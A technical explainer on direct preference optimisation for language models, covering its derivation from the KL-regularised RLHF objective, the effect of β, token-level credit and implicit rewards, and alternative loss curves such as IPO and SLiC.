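# Direct preference optimisation losses: KL regularisation, discounting and token-level credit

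## What direct preference optimisation is trained to do

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons. Each training example is a prompt with two responses, one of which a person or another model judged to be better, and training raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, introduced the method as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF trains a separate model to score responses and then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model on those scores, while DPO replaces both steps with a single supervised loss.

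Researchers have since proposed dozens of changes to that loss. Developers of open models still use DPO. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Lambert lists Olmo 3, SmolLM 3, Nemotron 3 and LFM2 as examples, all from 2025, though he thinks of DPO as a way to get a solid model rather than the best one.

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of these token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. The RLHF Book's *Definitions* uses the term for the model in training, seen as a probability distribution $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$, with parameters $\theta$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a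 frozen model, usually the checkpoint from which training starts. A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ ($w$ for "winner", $l$ for "loser").

The log-ratio of a response, $h_\theta(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, appears throughout what follows. It is zero when training begins, positive if training has made the response more likely, and negative if training has made it less likely.

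### The RLHF objective

To turn comparisons into scores, RLHF needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each response has a reward $r(x,y)$, and the chance that an annotator prefers one response to another is a logistic function of the difference:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

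Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If their rewards differ by 1.39, the one with the higher reward has an 80% chance. DPO relies on the fact that these chances depend only on the difference between the rewards.

With a reward in hand, RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

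The first term is the expected reward of the policy's own responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets its strength. Rafailov and colleagues include the penalty because a reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and because the policy can otherwise collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence is an asymmetric measure of how far one distribution is from another. The objective uses the reverse KL, $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log \pi(y) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)]$, which averages over the policy's samples. The forward KL swaps the two models and averages over the reference model's samples. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) explains that reverse KL discourages responses that are unlikely under the reference, while forward KL penalises the policy for giving too little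 probability to responses that the reference supports.

If a reference model gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10%, a policy that always gives A has a reverse KL of only $\ln(1/0.9) \approx 0.105$ but an infinite forward KL. This is why reverse KL is commonly called "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering". Lambert warns in *Lecture 10* against using these labels to predict what a model will forget, because the intuition assumes a distribution with one peak and language models' distributions have many.

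### From the objective to a loss

The derivation begins by solving the RLHF objective exactly. Fix a prompt, write the KL term as an expectation over the policy's responses, and divide everything by $-\beta$. Maximising the objective is then the same as minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x) - \log g(y)\big], \qquad g(y) = e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

This looks like a KL divergence between the policy and $g$, except that $g$ does not sum to one over all responses. Dividing it by its sum fixes that. The sum is the partition function,

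$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

and with it the quantity to minimise becomes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$, where

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

$Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are equal (Gibbs' inequality), so $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy. It is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose answer B in the example above earns one more unit of reward than A. The optimal policy then gives B 23% of the time at $\beta = 1$, up from 10% under the reference model, and more than 99.9% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$.

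The exponential form comes from the reverse KL penalty. A forward KL penalty leads to a different optimal policy, which *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives, so changing the divergence means redoing this derivation.

As a recipe for training, the formula is useless on its own, because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{470}$ responses of a hundred tokens. Rafailov and colleagues' move was to read the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

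$$r(x,y) = \beta\,h^*(y) + \beta\log Z(x),$$

where $h^*(y)$ is the log-ratio of the optimal policy, with $\pi^*$ in the place of $\pi_\theta$. The intractable term is still there, but it depends on the prompt alone. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so when this reward goes into the Bradley-Terry model, $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign and cancels:

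$$p(y_w \succ y_l\mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta\,h^*(y_w) - \beta\,h^*(y_l)\big).$$

Restricting rewards to the form $\beta$ times a log-ratio does not limit the preferences or optimal policies they can represent. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy. They also prove that every such family of rewards contains exactly one member of this form, provided the reference model gives every response some probability. That member is the implicit reward, and it is the sense in which the paper's subtitle calls a language model "secretly a reward model".

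What remains is ordinary maximum likelihood. Put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ where the unknown $\pi^*$ stood, and minimise the negative log-probability of the labels. For one pair, with $\Delta$ for the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected response's, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(\beta\Delta), \qquad \Delta = h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l).$$

The product $\beta\Delta$ is the margin. Computing it takes four log-probabilities per pair, two from the model being trained and two from the reference model. The reference model never changes, so its log-probabilities can come from a single pass over the dataset before training. According to Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, this halves peak memory.

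The choice of reference model matters more than one would expect from the code. Rafailov and colleagues use the model that generated the preference pairs when they have it. Otherwise, they fine-tune a model on the chosen responses and use that as the reference, so that it at least assigns the data reasonable probability.

### The gradient, and why wrongly ranked pairs count more

Differentiating the loss gives

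$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

A descent step follows the bracket, which pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down. The factor $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ decides how hard. It is one half at the start of training, when $\Delta = 0$. It approaches one for a pair that the implicit reward ranks the wrong way round by a wide margin, and zero for a pair it already ranks correctly by a wide margin. (Anyone checking an implementation against the 2023 paper should use the gradient in its main text, since the derivation in the appendix has the chosen and rejected responses exchanged inside the sigmoid.)

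The reference model is frozen, so it contributes nothing to the bracket and affects the update only through the factor that multiplies it. Without that factor, the method becomes unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one without limit. When Rafailov and colleagues tried this on summaries of Reddit posts, the trained model repeated the word "when" over and over.

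With this factor, DPO worked well in the paper's tests. On film-review sentiment, where a classifier supplied the true reward, DPO earned more reward than PPO (proximal policy optimisation, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF) at every level of KL, even when PPO trained on the true reward. On the Reddit summaries, GPT-4 rated DPO's output above the human-written reference about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. The models had at most 6 billion parameters, and the later comparisons that Lambert cites found reinforcement learning slightly better.

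### One pair in numbers

Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −41.0 and the rejected response −38.0. After some training the policy gives them −40.0 and −38.6. The log-ratios are +1.0 and −0.6, so $\Delta = 1.6$.

| | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Margin, βΔ | 0.16 | 1.6 |
| Implied chance that the chosen response wins | 0.540 | 0.832 |
| Loss | 0.616 | 0.184 |
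| Weight, σ(−βΔ) | 0.460 | 0.168 |
| Size of gradient with respect to Δ, β × weight | 0.046 | 0.168 |
| Weight if Δ were −1.6 instead | 0.540 | 0.832 |

Before training, every pair has a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ at any $\beta$. Measured against that starting loss, the same policy has made little progress on the same pair at $\beta = 0.1$ and a good deal at $\beta = 1$. The extra weight on wrongly ranked pairs also depends on $\beta$. A pair with $\Delta = -1.6$ gets about five times the weight of a pair with $\Delta = 1.6$ at $\beta = 1$, but only 1.17 times at $\beta = 0.1$.

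The policy in this example still gives the rejected response about four times the probability of the chosen one. The pair counts as correctly ranked because DPO always measures ranking relative to the reference model, whose ratio was twenty to one. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue against DPO on the grounds that a policy can keep lowering the loss while still favouring the responses that people rejected. They conclude that DPO and RLHF have different objectives whenever the RLHF-optimal policy itself favours a rejected response.

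That conclusion seems too strong. The substitution into the Bradley-Terry model involves differences in reward and holds whichever response the optimal policy favours, so both methods aim at the same $\pi^*$ given enough data and a flexible enough model. But the warning about the reference is sound, and it also applies to RLHF.

### What β sets, and what it does not

In the derivation, $\beta$ fixes how far the policy should move for a preference of given strength. If 80% of annotators would pick the chosen response, the reward difference is 1.39 and the optimal $\Delta$ is $1.39/\beta$, which is 1.39 at $\beta = 1$ and 13.9 at $\beta = 0.1$. For the pair above, where the chosen response starts 3.0 behind under the reference model, the optimal policy still favours the rejected response at $\beta = 1$ but overwhelmingly favours the chosen one at $\beta = 0.1$. A larger $\beta$ therefore keeps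 the optimal policy closer to the reference. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

Most datasets label each pair once. For a single label, the loss keeps falling as $\Delta$ grows and has no finite minimum, so the final policy depends a great deal on when the updates become too small to matter. This means $\beta$ does not directly control the KL divergence of the finished model. Lambert comes close to suggesting that it does when he describes DPO's final KL as static, fixed by the dataset and the chosen $\beta$.

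Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, follows this through. Because $\beta$ also multiplies the gradient, lowering it shrinks every step. If training effectively stops once the gradient with respect to $\Delta$ falls below some tolerance $\tau$, it stops at

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right).$$

This is zero at $\beta = 2\tau$, peaks near $\beta = 4.6\tau$ and then declines. Below $2\tau$ the policy hardly moves. Kruzhilov's runs with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model followed this pattern. The final KL was 0.83 per token at $\beta = 0.002$ and 0.54 at $\beta = 0.01$, while values below 0.002 left the model near its reference.

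Those runs used plain gradient descent, which shows the effect most clearly. Adaptive optimisers such as AdamW rescale their steps, which hides part of it. The fitted peak was also near $\beta = 0.003$, far below the usual 0.1, so around the usual value a smaller $\beta$ probably does let the policy move further from the reference model, in line with the textbook account. In practice, $\beta$ and the learning rate need to be tuned together, because changing $\beta$ also changes the effective learning rate.

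Because the loss depends only on the product $\beta\Delta$, loss values also don't show how far policies trained with different $\beta$ have moved from the reference. One has to measure the KL instead. Kruzhilov trained two models on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, one with $\beta = 0.01$ and one with $\beta = 0.02$ and half the learning rate. Their validation losses were nearly identical, but their KL from the reference differed by a factor of about three, and their win rates on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark differed by about 14 percentage points.

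We also cannot determine the right $\beta$ from the data. If annotators are noisier than the Bradley-Terry formula above assumes, the coefficient in the loss becomes the KL strength divided by the noise scale, and we cannot separate the two using preference labels alone.

### What the derivation leaves open

The reference model enters the objective through a KL penalty, and in the gradient it affects only how much weight each preference pair gets. Because that weight depends on the difference between the two responses' log-probability ratios to the reference, the loss can fall even while both responses become less likely. The designer therefore still has to choose how the reference should constrain the policy, including which loss curve or divergence to use.

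A response's log-ratio is an unweighted sum over its tokens, so the five-hundredth token counts exactly as much as the first. The derivation gives no evidence that it should. A preference label also covers a whole response, even when a single wrong digit decided the preference. DPO multiplies the gradient of every token in the pair by the same factor, whether the token is the wrong digit or a punctuation mark, so it doesn't identify which tokens deserve the credit or the blame.

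## How the loss is spread over the tokens of a response

DPO treats all tokens alike, but the trained policy's log-ratios differ considerably from token to token. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) shows that, for an optimal policy, each token's log-ratio times β equals the token's own reward plus the change in the value of what can still follow. The derivation also extends to losses that weight tokens unequally, and it shows which weights still amount to a KL penalty.

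### Text generation as a decision process

The original derivation treats a whole response as one action, but reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process, a series of choices in which each action earns a reward and leads to a new state. For a language model, the state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the first $t$ tokens of the response, and the action $a_t$ is the next token. The transition appends that token to the state, so it is deterministic and the process can never return to an earlier state. The process starts at the prompt, $s_0$, and stops at $s_T$, when the model produces its end-of-response token.

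Each token earns a reward $r_t = r(s_t, a_t)$, and the Bradley-Terry model now applies to the sum of these rewards. Ordinary RLHF, where a reward model scores only the finished response, is the case in which every token reward except the last is zero. The log-ratio splits up in the same way. Write

$$h_t = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

so that the response's log-ratio is the sum of the $h_t$.

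### How the value terms cancel

Let $V(s)$ be the value of a prefix: the largest expected reward, net of KL penalties, that any policy can collect from there to the end. A finished response has value zero. At a prefix $s$, the optimal policy picks the next-token distribution that maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a) + V(s') - \beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}\Big],$$

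where $s'$ is the prefix with $a$ appended. This is the RLHF problem again, with single tokens in place of responses and $r(s,a)+V(s')$ in place of the reward, so the solution has the same exponential form:

$$\pi^*(a\mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{(r(s,a)+V(s')-V(s))/\beta}.$$

Here $V(s)$ is also the normalising term, because it equals $\beta\log\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{(r(s,a)+V(s'))/\beta}$. Taking logarithms gives

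$$\beta h^*_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

The right-hand side is the token's advantage. Adding it up over the response, every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the two ends survive, and the last is zero:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\beta h^*_t = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t - V(s_0).$$

The start value $V(s_0)$ is the $\beta\log Z(x)$ of the original derivation. It cancels for the same reason, and the DPO loss comes out unchanged. (Rafailov and colleagues fold $\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ into their value terms, which changes the intermediate formulas but not the result.)

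The cancellation requires complete responses. If a training script cuts off long responses at a maximum length, the value at the cut is generally not zero and stays in the sum.

A small example shows where the credit goes. Suppose a response has two tokens, the first choosing a method and the second giving an answer. Only the right method followed by the right answer earns a reward, which is 1 and arrives with the second token. The reference model picks each token at random from two options, and β is 1. The optimal policy then has these log-ratios:

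| Response | First token | Second token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right method, right answer | +0.26 | +0.38 | +0.64 |
| Right method, wrong answer | +0.26 | −0.62 | −0.36 |
| Wrong method, either answer | −0.36 | 0 | −0.36 |

The failed responses all have the same sum of log-ratios, but in each one the negative log-ratio is on the token that caused the failure. The right method gets credit even though its own reward is zero, because it makes success possible. After the wrong method, the second token cannot change the outcome, so its probability stays the same as under the reference model.

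In this toy case, whole-response labels are enough to recover the table because there are only four responses and each prefix occurs in two of them. Real datasets almost never repeat a long prefix. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) similarly argues that the optimal token-level policy exists in theory but is hard to train, because the labels don't show which partial response was better. How DPO divides credit in practice therefore depends heavily on how the network generalises.

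### Letting the KL strength vary with the prefix

Nothing above requires β to be the same at every prefix. Let $\beta(s)$ be any positive function of the prefix, fixed before training, and change the objective to

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r_t - \beta(s_t)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

With a constant β, the token penalties add up to the KL over whole responses, so this is the old objective. For a constant strength, Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, derive the exponential policy with a Lagrange multiplier that makes the probabilities at one prefix sum to 1. Their argument handles each prefix separately, so the strength can differ between prefixes without disturbing it. Working backwards from the end of the response gives

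$$\beta(s_t)\,h^*_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

The values are new numbers, because they now include the new penalties, but they telescope exactly as before. With superscripts for the chosen and rejected responses, the loss for a pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\Big(\sum_t \beta(s^w_t)\,h^w_t - \sum_t \beta(s^l_t)\,h^l_t\Big).$$

So a token weight that depends only on the prefix is exactly the strength of the KL penalty at that prefix. A weight that shrinks with position, such as $\beta\gamma^t$, meets this condition because the prefix's length determines the position $t$. A weight computed from the frozen reference model's uncertainty about the next token also meets it.

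Dividing the identity by $\beta(s_t)$ shows that, for a given advantage, a larger weight means a smaller log-ratio. In the two-token example, doubling the weight at the first token lowers the optimal policy's chance of choosing the right method from 65% to 58%. So if a designer doubles the weight on an important token, hoping that the model will learn more from it, the optimal policy moves less there. But the larger weight also doubles that token's gradient at the start of training, so in a short run the token may well move more. β creates the same conflict for the loss as a whole.

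Preference data can't show which weighting is right. Both versions of the example fit the labels perfectly, since each implies a 73% chance that a successful response beats a failed one. They differ only in the policy they produce, so choosing between them requires either a view about where the policy should stay close to its reference or tests of the finished model.

### Weights that break the cancellation

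Suppose the weight $w(s,a)$ depends on the sampled token as well as the prefix. The matching penalty is the policy's average of $w(s,a)$ times the log-ratio. Maximising reward minus this penalty at one prefix, with a multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint that probabilities sum to 1, gives

$$w(s,a)\,h^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s') - w(s,a) - \lambda.$$

If every token at the prefix has the same weight, $w+\lambda$ is just $V(s)$ and the earlier identity returns. Otherwise

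$$w(s_t,a_t)\,h^*_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) + \big[\bar w(s_t) - w(s_t,a_t)\big],$$

where $\bar w(s_t)$ is the optimal policy's average weight at that prefix. The bracket does not telescope. Its sum generally differs between the two responses, and nobody can compute it in advance because it depends on the policy that training is meant to find. A loss that leaves it out aims at the optimum for a different reward, one with a bonus for every token whose weight is above average at its prefix.

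*TGDPO* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives a token-dependent weight differently and drops the leftover normalising terms because they don't depend on the policy being trained. Dropping them doesn't change the direction of the update on a single pair, but it does affect how much each pair counts relative to the others. By the same reasoning, DPO could drop its reference model, whose log-probabilities are also constants in the loss.

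Dividing each response's sum by its number of tokens causes a different failure. The same prefix can then have different weights in two responses of different lengths, so the weight is not a function of the prefix alone. If the chosen response has 50 tokens and the rejected one has 100, the start value enters the margin as $-V(s_0)/50 + V(s_0)/100$ and no longer cancels.

The same happens when chosen tokens get weight $c_w$ and rejected tokens get weight $c_l$, which leaves $(c_l - c_w)V(s_0)$ in the margin. Such a penalty would also make no sense while the model is generating a response, because the response is neither chosen nor rejected yet.

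The derivation supports an implementation only if the code could compute each token's weight from the prompt and the preceding tokens alone, before the model picks that token. A common mistake is to rescale the weights so that they average 1 over each response, which breaks this condition because the average includes later tokens. A weight that uses the current policy's probabilities may depend only on the prefix, but it changes during training, so the penalty it represents changes too. A loss that breaks the condition may still train a good model, but the evidence for it has to come from experiments rather than the derivation.

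### Many token rewards fit the same preferences

The telescoping sum also limits what anyone can learn about individual tokens. Take any function $\Phi$ of the prefix that is zero for finished responses, and replace the token reward with

$$r'_t = r_t + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

Over a whole response, the added terms sum to $-\Phi(s_0)$, which is the same for both responses in a pair. The new reward therefore gives the same preferences and optimal policy as the original. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) attribute this method, called potential-based shaping, to Ng and colleagues (1999).

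In the two-token example, one could give 0.5 for the right method, then add 0.5 for a right answer or subtract 0.5 for a wrong one, without changing any response's total. An annotator who marks the method and one who marks only the final answer would produce the same labels, and as Skalse and colleagues point out, no amount of preference data can distinguish two rewards that induce the same preferences. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that two rewards give every response from a given start the same total, up to a constant, only if they differ by shaping or on transitions that cannot occur from that start.

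DPO's implicit token reward, $\beta h_t$, belongs to this family. It is the original reward shaped with $\Phi = V$, as comparing the formula above with the identity for $\beta h^*_t$ shows. Rafailov and colleagues use this to extend the 2023 result from whole-response rewards to token rewards. They show that for any token reward, some policy's log-ratios produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy. But those log-ratios don't recover the original token rewards. In the example, the true reward for the first token was zero in every case, while the implicit reward was +0.26 or −0.36. A high implicit reward at a token may mean that the token is good in itself, or only that it leads to a state with a higher value.

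### Token credit in trained models

To see whether a trained model assigns credit sensibly, Rafailov and colleagues ran DPO on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, using the Reddit summarisation data, and coloured each token of a summary by its implicit reward. In one post, the writer had been offered a job at $38,000 and wondered whether to negotiate. The researchers took a correct summary and changed the offer to "250k" and the "entry level position" to a "management position". The implicit reward picked out both errors and changed little elsewhere, even for the tokens between them. In two other examples, it picked out a "busted knee" in a summary of a post about shin splints and an "iPhone" in a summary of a question about video cameras.

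These are three examples of blatant factual errors, and Rafailov and colleagues call the evidence qualitative. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) plots token rewards for a pair from UltraFeedback, with less favourable results. DPO gave nearly uniform rewards across tokens. It marked down several wrong tokens, including an incorrect "13", but missed subtler differences between the responses. This is only one pair, and the paper uses it to introduce a competing method. The token rankings also shift during training. *Se-DPO* (2026) reports limited overlap between the top 20% of tokens at earlier checkpoints and the top 20% at the last one.

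Beam search keeps several partial responses at once and extends the most probable ones. By the identity above, $\beta$ times the log-probability of the next few tokens under the optimal policy equals, up to a constant, the sum of their rewards, $\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for each token, and the value of the prefix reached. Searching for probable text under an optimal DPO policy is therefore the same as searching for high reward, and it needs no separate value model. Rafailov and colleagues tested this on 256 held-out prompts with models trained at three values of β, using GPT-4 to compare each output with the human-preferred summary. Five beams improved win rates by 10–15% over one beam. With more than five, the summaries became far longer and win rates fell, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of over-optimising the learned reward.

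The gain fits the theory, but it is weak evidence for token-level credit. The experiment compared beam widths on DPO models, so it doesn't show how much the same search would have helped the reference model.

### Why implicit rewards fall on average

In practice, even the chosen responses often become less likely during DPO training. Rafailov and colleagues explain part of this with a short identity. At any prefix, averaging the implicit reward over the reference model's own choices gives

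$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}\Big] = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi),$$

which is a forward KL with a minus sign. It is zero when training starts and negative as soon as the policy differs from the reference. In the earlier example with answers A and B, the optimal policy at β = 1 more than doubled the probability of B. The average log-ratio under the reference is still about −0.06, because A is the usual answer and fell from 90% to 77%.

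Fine-tuning the reference model on the chosen responses makes its samples resemble them, so the chosen responses' implicit reward should also fall on average. In the summarisation runs that began with this fine-tuning, the implicit rewards of both chosen and rejected responses fell while the margin between them grew. In the runs without it, the chosen responses' rewards stayed above zero and the average showed little trend.

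A falling chosen log-probability is therefore not a bug in itself. But the identity applies to fresh samples from the reference, whereas the chosen responses are a fixed set whose probability the loss directly pushes up. The identity also doesn't limit the fall or guarantee that the probability goes to better responses.

### Implicit rewards and surface wording

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested how well implicit rewards rank responses the model has not seen. They compared them with explicit reward models, which compute a score from the network's internal representation of the whole response. They trained both kinds from the same language models, with the same preference pairs and loss.

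Their explanation starts with how one training step affects other responses. Suppose a model gives "Yes" and "Sure" a 40% chance each as the next token, and some third token 20%. If only the output layer changes, a small step that raises the log-probability of "Yes" by 0.56 units lowers that of "Sure" by 0.44, because the two compete for the same probability. So rewarding one wording can penalise another with the same meaning. Responses don't compete this way in an explicit reward model, and the rewards of responses with similar representations rise together.

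Razin and colleagues prove an extreme version for one-token responses and fixed internal representations. In this setting, an implicit reward model is exactly 50% accurate on pairs of tokens absent from its training data, however long it trains. The chosen and rejected tokens have the same normalising term, which cancels, so training never changes the difference in implicit reward between two unseen tokens.

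In a controlled experiment, they wrote four responses that agree with a statement and four that disagree, and trained four small models to prefer agreement. Both kinds of reward model ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases the explicit models still scored 100%, while the implicit models scored about 2%, far worse than guessing. Larger tests used six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, with these mean accuracies:

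| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | Same distribution | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated | 0.665 | 0.602 |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 0.621 | 0.720 |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Same distribution | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| RewardMATH | Another mathematics set | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 0.505 | 0.517 |

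One rival explanation was that implicit reward models have a harder task because they must learn to generate good responses as well as recognise them. The researchers tested this on the problem of finding a route through a graph that visits every point once and returns to the start. The implicit model distinguished valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy, slightly better than the explicit model, even though it never generated a valid route.

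None of this contradicts the telescoping identity, which describes the optimal policy and not how a network trained on limited data will generalise. But it does make the coloured summaries harder to interpret. The model could give "250k" a low implicit reward because it judges that the figure contradicts the post, or because of which words tended to appear in rejected summaries. Editing a summary by hand can't distinguish these explanations without also testing paraphrases of the correct version. The same doubt applies to any method that uses a DPO model's implicit rewards to decide which tokens matter. However, implicit reward models don't always generalise worse than explicit ones. Those trained on chat beat the explicit models by ten points on mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues do not establish why.

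## Choosing the loss curve and the divergence that hold the model to its reference

In the derivation of DPO, the logistic curve and the KL penalty arrive together, but a designer can change either one alone. Let $u(y) = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, so that $\log u(y)$ is the log-ratio. Nearly every loss below has the form

$$\mathcal{L} = \ell(m), \qquad m = \beta\big[\varphi(u(y_w)) - \varphi(u(y_l))\big].$$

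The curve $\ell$ sets how strongly training pushes at a given margin $m$. The link function $\varphi$ comes from the divergence and sets how much a change in probability adds to the margin. DPO uses the logistic curve and $\varphi = \log$, which gives the margin $\beta\Delta$.

### Three curves for the same margin

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, treat each preference pair as a problem in binary classification, with the margin as the classifier's score. Any convex curve that slopes downwards at zero then pushes in the right direction. Three textbook curves correspond to methods that already existed:

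| Method | Curve | Loss for one pair | Where it stops widening the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Logistic | $\log(1+e^{-\beta\Delta})$ | Never |
| IPO (identity preference optimisation) | Squared | $(\beta\Delta - 1)^2$ | At $\beta\Delta = 1$, and it pulls back beyond that |
| SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) | Hinge | $\max(0,\, 1-\beta\Delta)$ | At $\beta\Delta = 1$ |

Tang and colleagues prove that minimising such a loss gives the optimal KL-regularised policy for whichever reward minimises a loss with the same curve. Changing the curve therefore changes the reward that the policy fits, but the penalty in the underlying objective remains the reverse KL.

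The original IPO loss is $(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\tau})^2$, so the $\beta$ in the table is $2\tau$, and copying a setting of $\tau = 0.1$ into $\beta$ doubles the target gap from 5 to 10. The published SLiC-HF also differs from the hinge loss above. It compares plain log-probabilities, without the reference model, and adds a supervised term to limit how far the model moves. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) uses the hinge loss with the reference model, which is the version that belongs in this family.

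The curves differ most in how they treat the strength of a preference. Suppose many annotators compare the same two responses, and the policy can set $\Delta$ for that pair freely. The best value of $\beta\Delta$ is then:

| Share preferring the chosen response | Logistic | Squared | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 100% | Infinite | 1 | 1 or more |

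The logistic curve recovers the log-odds that one response beats the other. The squared curve recovers the share of comparisons that response wins, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The hinge recovers only which response wins more often.

### Why near-certain preferences defeat the penalty

The bottom row of that table illustrates the argument for IPO. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) considers two responses, one of which every annotator prefers. Under the Bradley-Terry model, only an infinite reward difference can produce a 100% preference. The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds between the two responses by $e^{(r_1-r_2)/\beta}$, which is then infinite for every finite $\beta$, so the losing response gets probability zero however strong the KL penalty is.

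Small samples of preferences are often unanimous even though people rarely all agree. If 80% of people would choose a response, three independent labels all favour it 51% of the time. Usually there is only one label, which is always unanimous. Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF suffers less from this because its separately trained reward model underfits, which keeps the rewards finite. DPO has no separate reward model, and its reward gap stays finite only because training stops.

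With no penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) attributes the name "preference collapse" to Xiao and colleagues, who found that it affects minority preferences most. If 60% of annotators prefer A to B and the reference model gives both equal probability, the optimal policy at $\beta = 1$ gives A 60% of the time and B 40%, but the probability of B falls to zero as $\beta$ approaches zero.

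IPO's remedy is to change what the policy maximises. Azar and colleagues write a general objective,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi(p(y\succ y'))\big] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution that produced the dataset's responses and $\Psi$ is any non-decreasing function. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, choosing the log-odds for $\Psi$ gives back RLHF and DPO. The log-odds are unbounded, and they value an increase from 99.0% to 99.3% as much as one from 50% to 60%. IPO uses the probability itself, which cannot exceed 1, so the penalty always has something finite to balance.

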